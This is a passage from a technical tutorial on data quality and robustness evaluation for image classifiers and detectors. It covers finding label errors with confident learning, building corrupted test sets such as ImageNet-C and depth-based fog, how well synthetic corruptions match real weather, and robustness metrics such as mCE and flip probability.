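$D$ is the number of columns, $g_j$ is the gate of column $j$, and $h_j$ is an earlier value of that gate, which the method updates every few passes through the data. The weight $w_j$ is larger for columns with a lower quality score $q_j$, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, $w_j = 1-q_j$, so a column with a quality of 0.4 gets six times the penalty of a column with a quality of 0.9 for the same change in its gate. The gate of a bad column therefore changes slowly, which should keep the network from fitting that column's errors. The gate can still be large, since gates can start at the quality scores, at 1 or at random values. Later weights in the network can also partly undo a gate's effect.

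Sabella and colleagues tested QuAIL on 50 public datasets after corrupting about 10% of the training values, and up to 40% in the worst columns. They filled missing values with each column's median or most common category, and left the labels and test data clean. Compared with an ordinary neural network, QuAIL improved classification by an average of 0.99% with random corruption and 1.90% with corruption that depended on the values. For predicting numbers, the average gains were 2.99% and 1.30%, respectively. Datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows gained most.

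These gains are small compared with the damage. In classification, the ordinary network's average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 78.8 on clean data to 76.0 with random corruption. QuAIL raised it to 76.7, recovering about a quarter of the loss. On one dataset of car ratings, the score fell from 98.2 to 66.3 and QuAIL raised it only to 68.2, so cleaning would help far more there. Sabella and colleagues also started from the best ordinary networks and then tuned QuAIL's extra settings, so part of a 1% gain may come from the additional search. QuAIL makes most sense for small tables that nobody can repair, and it depends on quality scores that are roughly right.

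### Finding wrong labels

Collecting more data can compensate for random label errors but not systematic ones. If annotators mislabel 10% of stop signs and pick the wrong label at random, "stop" is still by far the most common label for those signs, and a larger dataset makes that clearer. If they label 60% of "no left turn" signs as "no right turn", most labels for that sign are wrong, and more data from the same annotators reinforces the error.

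Checking every label by hand is expensive, so teams use a program to find suspects first. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method. It works with any classifier that outputs a probability for each class:

1. Split the data into four parts, train on three and predict on the fourth. Repeat this until every image has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
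2. For each class, take all images with that label and average the probability that the model gave to the label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and pick the most probable of them as the likely true class.
4. Count the images for every pair of given label and likely class. Where the two differ, the image is a suspect.
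5. Rank the suspects by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the best alternative, then remove them or show them to a person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "stop" and 0.6 for "yield". An image labelled "yield" gets a probability of 0.85 for "stop" and 0.10 for "yield", so the method flags it as suspect. Another image with the same label gets 0.70 and 0.25. Its most probable class is also "stop", but neither value reaches its threshold, so the method does not flag it. Separate thresholds matter because a network may be overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others.

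Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after changing some of the training labels. With 40% of the labels wrong and the errors spread over all pairs of classes, ordinary training reached 60.2% accuracy on clean test data, and training after removing the examples flagged as mislabeled reached 86.7%. When the errors fell on fewer pairs of classes, which is closer to how people mislabel images, confident learning reached 86.9%, while Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, dropped from 76.1% to 59.8%. With 70% of the labels wrong, no method worked well, and every variant of confident learning scored below 42%.

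The suspects need checking. With 20% of labels wrong, the default version found at least 86% of the errors, but about a third of its suspects had correct labels. On the training images of ImageNet, where errors are much rarer, 58% of a sample of 500 suspects had a real problem, such as a wrong label or two equally valid ones. Removing suspects, up to 10% of that training set, improved accuracy only slightly. The method therefore helps most when many labels are wrong, but not too many.

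It also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends on the true class, not the individual image. The artificial errors on CIFAR-10 fit this assumption, but errors on blurred photographs don't. A network often spreads its probability for a blurred sign over many classes. The probability for every class may then fall below its threshold, and the search can miss a wrong label on that image.

### Wrong labels in the test set

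Errors in test labels can lead a team to choose the wrong model, and even famous test sets contain many of them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021) used confident learning to flag likely errors in ten of these sets, then showed flagged examples to five paid reviewers each. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets. The estimates were 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches).

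The ImageNet figure is a minimum because reviewers saw only the images that the program had flagged. When experts also checked unflagged images, they found problems with 16% of them, which puts the total near 20%. That total includes images that show two valid classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images contain no object from any ImageNet class. ImageNet-C applies its corruptions to the same photographs and keeps their labels, so it inherits these errors.

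Label errors in a test set can change how models rank, depending on how many errors there are and which models they favour. Correcting ImageNet's labels barely changed the ranking of the 34 classifiers that Northcutt and colleagues compared, but the order nearly reversed on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th after correction, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large networks had probably learned labelling mistakes from the training set that also appeared in the test set. If 9% of test images were mislabelled, instead of ImageNet's 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

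Rankings can change sooner when models are trained in different ways. In the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 87.1% on the old labels, ahead of the 86.7% for SigLIP2-g, which was trained on captioned pictures. On the new labels, SigLIP2-g led by 89.0% to 88.2%. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains. Some of the top vision-language models, including two versions of InternVL2.5, then dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

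If the budget covers checking only some of the labels, the test set should come first. It is usually much smaller than the training set, and without correct test labels nobody can tell whether cleaning the training set has helped. Images that every model gets wrong are a good place to start. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and found that 61% of the images that all 66 misclassified had wrong labels, compared with 11% overall.

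Checking only these failures would overstate the models' accuracy, because a model is also marked correct when it repeats a wrong label. Guo measured this on ImageNet-Hard, a test set built from images that an earlier model couldn't classify. Accepting the corrected classes as well as the original labels raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the images that contain an ImageNet class, accepting only classes that are really in the picture raised it by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because 13% of the answers previously marked correct were now marked wrong. A team should therefore also check a random sample of the images its models got right.

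## Building a test set of noisy, blurred and weather-affected images

Once the test labels are right, a team needs test images with the kinds of damage expected in use. For a model that has to work in fog, the most direct test is photographs taken in fog. But these take a long time to collect and have to be labeled, and nobody can photograph a busy street twice with only the fog changed. Adding synthetic fog to a clean photograph avoids these problems, because the label carries over and any change in the prediction must come from the fog. However, synthetic fog may not affect a model the way real fog does.

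### Noise

Most of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are simple arithmetic on pixel values. The settings below are for full-size images and come from yamle, a Python library that includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code.

Gaussian noise imitates the grain in photos taken in low light. The code adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero to every colour value. The curve's standard deviation rises from 8% of the brightness range (about 20 of 255 levels) at the mildest of the five severities to 38% (about 97 levels) at the strongest.

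Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. That is 10% of the signal at 100 photons and 20% at 25, so cutting the light to a quarter doubles the relative noise. The ImageNet-C code treats a fully bright value as an average of 60 photons at severity 1 and only 3 at severity 5, draws a random count and scales it back to a brightness. At severity 5, a value a tenth as bright averages 0.3 photons and comes out as zero about three times in four.

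Impulse noise replaces random values with the minimum or maximum, as a bit error or a dead sensor element might. It replaces 3% of values at severity 1 and 27% at severity 5. The code picks values separately in the red, green and blue channels, so at severity 5 about 61% of pixels have a wrong value in at least one channel ($1-0.73^3$).

### Blur, snow, frost and compression

Blur is a convolution, the same sliding weighted sum that image networks use, but with fixed weights. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc, so defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average over a disc whose radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels. Camera movement spreads each point along a line, so motion blur averages along a line.

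Blurring a row of pixels by averaging each value with its two neighbours turns a sharp edge with the values 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 into 0, 0, 85, 170, 255, 255. The edge is softer, but the two sides still reach 0 and 255. A bright line one pixel wide, 0, 0, 255, 0, 0, becomes 0, 85, 85, 85, 0 and loses two thirds of its contrast. Blur therefore erases the thin strokes of the digits on a speed-limit sign before it erases the sign's outline.

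Frost and snow are overlays. The frost code blends the image with a photograph of ice crystals. At severity 5, it multiplies the image by 0.6 and the frost by 0.75, then adds them, so a pixel value of 80 under a frost value of 200 becomes 198. The snow code scatters bright specks, enlarges them, smears them into streaks and adds them to a paler version of the image. Neither calculation uses distance, so the flakes are the same size in front of a near sign as in front of a distant one.

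JPEG compression saves space by rounding. The encoder measures how strongly each cosine pattern appears in a block of 8 × 8 pixels, divides this strength by a step size and keeps the nearest whole number. With a step of 10, a strength of 37 becomes 4, which the decoder turns back into 40. With a step of 80, the same strength becomes 0, and the block loses that pattern. Lower quality settings use larger steps, so fine detail disappears and the edges of the blocks start to show. ImageNet-C uses quality settings from 25 down to 7 out of 100.

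Copies of such code can differ even when the corruptions have the same names. For example, yamle replaces the original motion blur with its own version. Its code fills in a column of weights, so images blur roughly up and down, although a comment describes the line of weights as horizontal. The frost function in yamle stops with an error for any image larger than 64 pixels. A team that borrows corruption code should inspect the resulting images before looking at any scores.

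### Fog and distance

Fog scatters light out of the path between an object and the camera, and scatters daylight into it. The standard formula is

$$I = Jt + A(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

$J$ is the clean pixel value, $I$ is the foggy one and $A$ is the brightness of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the object's distance $d$ increases, and $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is.

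Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 per metre, $A$ is 230 and a sign stands 20 metres away. Then $\beta d = 1$ and $t = 0.37$. A pixel value of 80 becomes 80 × 0.37 + 230 × 0.63, or about 175. A neighbouring pixel value of 120 becomes about 190, so the contrast between them shrinks from 40 to about 15.

The ImageNet-C code makes fog without using $d$. It generates a random cloud pattern, adds it to the image and rescales the result to fit the brightness range. If the brightest pixel in the image is white, severity 1 divides all contrast by 2.5 and severity 5 divides it by 4. The table compares severity 1 with the formula above.

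| Distance | Light that gets through | Pixel of 80 becomes | Contrast of 40, depth-based fog | Contrast of 40, ImageNet-C fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 78% | 113 | 31 | 16 |
| 20 m | 37% | 175 | 15 | 16 |
| 60 m | 5% | 223 | 2 | 16 |

A flat fog overlay and simulated fog that accounts for distance degrade the image about equally at 20 metres. The overlay makes a nearer sign harder to read than real fog would, and leaves a distant one visible when it should be almost gone. This hardly matters for a product photographed on a table, but for a car, the main thing to test is the distance at which a sign or a pedestrian disappears.

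In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) use the depth-based formula for one of 20 corruptions, most of which account for the scene's geometry. To simulate defocus, they split a picture into layers by distance, blur each layer according to how far it lies from the part in focus, and recombine the layers. For motion blur, they turn the picture into a cloud of points in space, move a virtual camera through it, fill the gaps that open up and combine the views. Near objects smear more than distant ones, as they do when photographed from a moving car. Their low-light corruption darkens the image before adding shot and electronic noise.

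Ordinary photographs don't record depth, so Kar and colleagues estimated it for the ImageNet validation images with MiDaS, a network that predicts depth from a single picture. The resulting test set, ImageNet-3DCC, can include near and far defocus, camera motion and depth-based fog. It can't include corruptions that relight the scene or hide one object behind another, because those need a full 3D model. Using depth adds little computing time. Depth-based blur took 0.87 seconds for 128 images, compared with 0.54 seconds for flat blur.

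Any mistakes in the predicted depth carry over into ImageNet-3DCC's images. MiDaS also predicts relative distances, not metres, so a thickness of 0.05 per metre has no exact meaning when applied to its predictions. Kar and colleagues report that their corruptions reveal much the same weaknesses as photorealistic computer graphics, but both kinds of image are synthetic.

### The design of ImageNet-C

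Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed the list of corruptions in advance so that researchers couldn't pick the ones their own model handled well. They chose 15 types in four categories and added one more per category for tuning.

| Category | Test corruptions | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
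| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

Frosted-glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, and zoom blur averages several enlarged copies of the image, as if the camera had moved quickly forward. The elastic transform stretches and squeezes small regions. Speckle noise is stronger in brighter pixels, and spatter simulates drops of rain or mud on the lens.

Each type of corruption has five severities, which gives 75 versions of the 50,000 validation images, or 3.75 million pictures. Where possible, the code also varies the corruption within a severity, so every picture gets its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a team that generates its own corrupted images without this compression will test on slightly different pictures.

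The main rule is that nobody should train on the 15 test corruptions, and anyone who does should say so. The test is meant to measure how a model copes with damage it hasn't seen, so training on these corruptions would make the model look more robust than it is. Training on other distortions, including uniform noise, is allowed. Teams can use the four extra types to compare settings without using the test corruptions. But some of the extra types closely resemble test corruptions, as Gaussian blur does defocus blur, so tuning on them probably still gives a small advantage.

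The amount of corruption a severity number stands for also depends on the size of the image. In yamle, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 10% of the brightness range for images 32 pixels wide, the size used in CIFAR-10. On a full-size image, that much noise would fall between severities 1 and 2.

### What a severity number measures

Severities 1 to 5 are positions in a list of settings that someone chose separately for each corruption. Three common measures estimate how strong a corruption is by comparing the corrupted image with the original.

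PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the images pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching pixel values in the clean and corrupted images. For 8-bit images, PSNR is 28.1 decibels if every pixel is off by 10 levels and 22.1 if every pixel is off by 20, so a lower PSNR means larger errors. PSNR depends only on the size of these errors, so it can be the same for a corruption that leaves every shape intact and one that destroys them.

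SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS feeds both images through a trained network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. It equals 0 for identical images and rises with damage.

Becker and colleagues measured all three for photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection. The table gives part of their results for the ImageNet-C corruptions.

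| Corruption | PSNR at severity 1 / 3 / 5 | LPIPS at severity 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 / 15.8 / 10.6 | 0.33 / 0.51 / 0.66 |
| Motion blur | 23.8 / 20.2 / 18.5 | 0.20 / 0.36 / 0.46 |
| JPEG | 28.1 / 26.7 / 24.4 | 0.22 / 0.29 / 0.42 |
| Fog | 13.9 / 12.3 / 11.8 | 0.21 / 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Elastic transform | 14.4 / 18.7 / 18.2 | 0.42 / 0.21 / 0.40 |

Severity 3 means different amounts of damage for different corruptions, and the steps between levels are uneven. Noise gets much worse from level to level, while the PSNR for fog barely changes after severity 1. The elastic transform even gets weaker between severities 1 and 3, so a chart of its results could show accuracy rising with severity.

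The measures also disagree. By PSNR, the mildest fog does more damage than moderate noise, because fog brightens the whole picture and PSNR counts every brightened pixel as an error. By LPIPS, the mildest fog does far less damage. Becker and colleagues therefore use these numbers to describe the image, not to predict how well a model will do.

Their tables also contain values that look like software faults. In their second set of corruptions, taken from research on how people judge image quality, impulse noise left the pictures essentially unchanged at all five severities. The strongest JPEG setting had a PSNR of 0.49 decibels, a typical error of about 241 levels out of 255. Turning an ordinary photograph completely black would cause a smaller error. The SSIM values can't all be right either, because the strongest Gaussian blur has nearly the same PSNR in both sets (20.8 and 21.3), but the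 measured loss of structure is 12 times larger in one than in the other. Measuring every corruption at every severity before running a model is therefore worthwhile, since a corruption that does nothing will make any model look robust.

Becker and colleagues then built COCO-Degradation, which applies 59 corruptions at five severities to 5,000 COCO images. It combines 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from image-quality research and 16 that imitate camera and system faults, such as a damaged sensor or a bad cable. They tested mainly YOLOv10-m, a fast object detector, and checked the results on three others. At the same severity number, the ImageNet-C-style corruptions generally lowered the detection score more than the image-quality ones did. Becker and colleagues attribute this to design, since ImageNet-C corruptions are meant to break models and image-quality corruptions are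 meant to get visibly worse at each step. That is plausible, but corruptions that changed nothing may account for part of the gap. Some of the camera and system faults caused abrupt failures that the other two groups didn't reproduce well.

The elastic transform in COCO-Degradation also moves objects within the picture but leaves the boxes that mark the correct answers where they were. A detector can therefore lose points for correctly locating a shifted object.

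Severity levels can be made comparable across corruptions by matching them on a measure of image similarity. Kar and colleagues chose the strength of each 3D corruption so that its average SSIM equalled that of the 2D version at the same level. This makes it fair to compare 2D blur with depth-based blur, but it doesn't establish which level corresponds to images from a camera on a wet evening.

### Synthetic corruption compared with real weather

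Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied this question using driving scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel with a class such as road, car or person. The score, mean intersection over union, is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes.

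All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities. Agnihotri and colleagues tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC), a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. The "correspondences" are pictures of the same places in normal conditions.

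They then asked whether the networks that did well on synthetic images also did well on real ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Synthetic images | Real images (ACDC) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
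| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall figure supports using synthetic corruption to rank models, but not to predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Suppose three networks score 60, 55 and 50 in synthetic fog and 40, 35 and 30 in real fog. The correlation is 1, but the synthetic test overstates every score by 20 points. A team can accept that error when choosing the better of two networks, but not when deciding whether a car may drive in fog.

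For fog and night, even the ranking is doubtful. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, is about 12% for fog and 7% for brightness against night. The fog figure is probably low because the synthetic fog was the flat overlay, which leaves distant cars visible. The night figure is probably low because the brightness corruption in the ImageNet-C code only makes pictures lighter, which is close to the opposite of night, and lacks the noise of a dark scene. That figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a proper simulation of darkness would work.

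Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, which is harder to explain. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that networks may respond similarly to a translucent frost overlay and to real fog. The correlations may also partly reflect a network's overall quality, since a good network tends to do better on every test, including tests that have nothing in common with fog. A high correlation therefore isn't proof that the images resemble each other.

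Agnihotri and colleagues go further and conclude from the overall figure that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. Their own results for fog and night contradict this, and elsewhere they limit the claim to relative comparisons, which the evidence does support, and call for better synthetic corruptions. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), from the same research group, repeats the claim on a larger scale, with 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. But it tested the detectors only on synthetic images, so the detector results can't show whether synthetic results carry over to real images.

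A much larger study of classifiers found nearly the opposite. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 image corruptions and seven sets of unmodified photographs. They found that robustness to synthetic changes transferred little or not at all to natural ones.

The two studies differ in what they count as robustness. Taori and colleagues first remove the part of a score that ordinary accuracy explains:

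$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the changed one. The function $\beta$, unrelated to the fog thickness above, gives the changed-set accuracy of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. If models with 76% on the standard test set usually get 64% on the changed one, a model that gets 76% and 66% has an effective robustness $\rho$ of 2 points.

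Without this correction, almost any two tests of the same models will agree. On ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs of the same classes, standard accuracy predicted the ordinary models' results almost perfectly. So the 0.759 correlation for driving scenes may partly reflect that some networks are better overall. A team can check this in an afternoon by computing the correlation between clean scores and real-weather scores. If it is just as high, the corrupted images predicted the real-weather ranking no better than clean images did.

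The studies also used different photographs. To test natural changes, Taori and colleagues used new collections, objects in unusual settings, neighbouring video frames and pictures that an earlier network had got wrong. None of these isolates fog, snow or night. Training against synthetic noise unsurprisingly doesn't help a classifier recognise a chair lying on its side, but this is little evidence about whether synthetic snow can substitute for real snow. The ACDC comparison is more relevant for a camera that will be used in bad weather, despite its weaker method.

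Later work suggests that the choice of corruptions matters. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes a method for selecting sets of synthetic corruptions, and reports that these sets predict robustness to natural changes better than existing benchmarks do. This fits the driving results, where snow predicted well and fog badly. But a set that works for known natural changes could fail on new ones, so it needs to be tested on photographs that weren't used to select it.

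### Choosing corruptions for a particular use

A test set built for one purpose can differ a good deal from ImageNet-C. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, built one for networks that count people in crowds, usually from surveillance cameras. They chose 23 corruptions by following the image from the scene through the lens, sensor and encoder to the network. These include lens flare, blown-out highlights and lost video packets, none of which is in ImageNet-C.

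They set the strength of corruptions that have a physical control, such as exposure or video compression, in that control's own units. They scaled other effects, such as the length of a motion blur, to the typical spacing between heads, because a five-pixel blur that is harmless in a sparse crowd ruins an image of a dense one. They adjusted rain and snow until contrast, brightness and colour fell within the range of labelled photographs of real weather. They then reviewed the images to confirm that the labelled people were still visible. Seven of the corruptions crop, warp or cover part of the picture, so for these they removed the hidden heads from the correct count.

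Blur of the distant part of the scene raised the counting error most, by an average of 99% across 26 networks and four datasets. Blown-out highlights were next at 86%, followed by depth-based haze (84%), Gaussian noise (82%) and lens flare (66%). A cast shadow raised the error by only 12%. This order depends on how strong Hasan and Peng made each corruption, and they don't claim the strengths are equal. Still, a test based on the standard list would have left out two of the five most damaging conditions. The networks' accuracy on clean images also didn't reliably predict their accuracy on corrupted ones, so testing on corrupted images added information in this case.

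For a camera that reads road signs, a team could proceed as follows.

1. **List the conditions.** Write down what can go wrong at each stage between the street and the network. Weather records, camera logs and past complaints show how often each problem occurs. Rare conditions belong on the list too if a mistake in them would be dangerous.

2. **Pick a calculation that follows the cause.** Use depth-based fog when distance matters. For night, darken the picture and add shot noise. For a moving car, blur near objects more than far ones.

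3. **Set the strength in units that someone can measure.** If a sign crosses the frame at 600 pixels per second and the shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second, the blur is 6 pixels long. For fog, weather services define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of the light gets through. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, $\beta$ is 3 divided by the visibility, so a visibility of 200 metres gives 0.015 per metre.

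4. **Go beyond the expected range.** Becker and colleagues note that a detector can hold up through all five standard levels and then fail sharply just past them. A few stronger settings show how much margin there is.

5. **Inspect the images.** Compute PSNR and LPIPS for every setting to find corruptions that do nothing or far too much, and look at a few dozen pictures from each. Remove pictures whose sign a person can no longer identify, and move the boxes if the corruption moves the objects.

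6. **Combine corruptions in the order in which the camera would.** A wet evening brings haze, blur, noise and compression together, and the order changes the result. If random noise varies by 30 levels and a later step averages nine neighbouring pixels, only 10 levels of noise remain. If the blur comes first, all 30 remain. In a camera, haze and blur come before sensor noise, and compression comes last.

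7. **Keep some types out of training.** Otherwise the test can't show how the model copes with damage that nobody anticipated.

8. **Check against real photographs.** Even 300 labelled pictures taken in fog will give an accuracy near 70% with a margin of about 5 points either way. Compare the loss on these with the loss on synthetic fog, as well as the order of the candidate models. If real fog costs 20 points and synthetic fog costs 8, adjust the simulation, then test the adjusted version on a fresh set of real photographs.

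## Scoring a model on corrupted images, and what current models score

Testing a model on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity. Researchers usually combine them into a single score, and which of two models looks more robust can depend on the score they choose.

### Corruption error and mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich start from the error rate, the share of images that a classifier gets wrong. For each corruption $c$, they add up the error rates $E$ of classifier $f$ at the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

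$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

A network's corruption error is its error rate on a type of corruption divided by AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption. If AlexNet gets 90% of noisy images wrong and another network gets 72% wrong, the second network's corruption error for noise is 80%. Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions.

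ResNet-50 scored 80, 82 and 83 on the three kinds of noise, and 75, 89, 78 and 80 on the four kinds of blur. It scored 78 on snow, 75 on frost, 66 on fog and 57 on brightness, and 71, 85, 77 and 77 on the digital corruptions. The mean of these 15 scores is 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, a difference that rounding can explain. This means ResNet-50 made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the images wrong.

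Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also gives more weight to improvements on corruptions that AlexNet handles better. If AlexNet gets 60% of JPEG-compressed images and 90% of noisy images wrong, a network that cuts its error rate by 9 points on both lowers its corruption error by 15 points for JPEG compression but only 10 for noise.

### Better mCE, worse relative mCE

A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on all images, clean ones included. Relative mCE tries to remove this effect by subtracting each network's clean error first:

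$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

On clean images, AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong and ResNet-50 gets 23.9% wrong. Suppose that under some corruption these error rates rise to 80% and 62%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 62/80, or about 78%, an improvement on AlexNet's 100%. But its error rate rose by 38.1 points, compared with 36.5 for AlexNet, so its relative corruption error is 38.1/36.5, or about 104%. The published averages follow the same pattern, with mCE falling from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50 while relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0.

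Mean corruption error (mCE) or plain accuracy on corrupted images is a better guide than relative mCE for choosing a model, because users are affected by how many mistakes the model makes rather than by how much its accuracy drops. Relative mCE can give a bad model a good score. A classifier that guesses at random is just as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones, so it scores 0, the best possible score for a model that doesn't improve under corruption. Relative mCE is more useful for judging whether a new training method made a network more robust or only more accurate.

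Later networks in the same study improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. DenseNet-121 misclassified 25.6% of clean images, more than ResNet-50, but had a lower mCE (73.4). A team choosing between those two on clean accuracy alone would have picked the one that does worse on corrupted images.

### Flip probability

For video, it also matters whether a model keeps changing its mind. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test set, ImageNet-P, from sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes slightly at each step, for example by sliding one pixel sideways. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label changes:

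$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left(f(x_j^{(i)})\neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of sequences, $n$ is the number of frames in each, and the term in the sum is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. A classifier that labels five frames "stop, stop, yield, stop, stop" changes its label at two of four steps, so its flip probability is 50%. For added noise, where the frames don't follow from one another, the formula compares each frame with the clean first one. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate.

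ResNet-18's predicted label changed at 15.6% of the steps when the image gradually changed scale. At that rate, the label for one object changes nearly five times over 30 steps.

The measure needs no labels, so a team can compute it on its own video. However, a classifier that calls every sign "yield" gets a perfect score, so the team also needs to measure accuracy. Accuracy can improve while predictions become less steady. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, lowered the VGG-19 network's mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 but made its predictions less steady.

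### What an average hides

SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Its corruption error is 97 for fog but 134 for JPEG compression, so on heavily compressed images it would make about a third more errors than AlexNet, a much larger gap than the average suggests.

Even an average weighted by how often each condition occurs is a poor summary when a condition lasts. A car may drive in fog for an hour, and good results on JPEG images don't help during that hour. In that case the team should report the worst result among the conditions it expects the car to handle. Adding harsher settings to the test can worsen that result but never improve it, so two models' worst results are comparable only if both were tested on the same settings.

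The rate of severe failures is a measure between the average and the worst case. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) counts a failure as severe if a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy under a corruption, and reports the share of settings in which this happens. This separates a model with one weakness from a model with many. However, the rate counts every setting equally, regardless of how often a camera encounters it. Ten of the 42 graded corruptions in the benchmark change only colour or tone, so a model that handles those changes well gets a low failure rate even if the images from its camera are mostly degraded by blur.

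The most useful thing to publish is the full table, with every corruption at every severity, because readers with a different camera can then compute their own average.

### ImageNet-C from 2019 to DINOv3

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) introduced a network of about 7 billion weights that learned from unlabelled photographs. To test it as a classifier, they froze those weights and trained only a linear probe, a single layer that turns the network's output into class scores. They also tested other large networks, including DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, as well as PEcore, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, which learned from captioned images. Lower is better in the last column.

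| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet only | 56.5% | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet only | 79.0% | 62.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | Captioned images | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captioned images | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| PEcore | Captioned images | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 88.4% | 19.6 |

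AlexNet's error rate can't exceed 100%, so DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 means it gets at most 19.6% of the corrupted images wrong on average. It gets 11.6% of the clean images wrong, so corruption adds at most 8 points to its average error rate. Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels that ImageNet-C inherits from ImageNet. This average doesn't have much room left to improve, although a single corruption could still raise the error rate by far more than 8 points.

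The score fell from 76.7 to 19.6 partly because the newer networks are much larger and trained on far more images. Size alone doesn't explain the fall, since EVA-CLIP has about 18 billion weights and scores worse than DINOv3. Clean accuracy doesn't explain it either, since SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images but scores 30.0. The training data probably matters a great deal. A large collection of photographs from the web almost certainly contains blurred, foggy and heavily compressed ones, so such damage is no longer new to the network. A low score now shows that a network handles these 15 corruptions well, but it is weaker evidence that the network would handle a new one.

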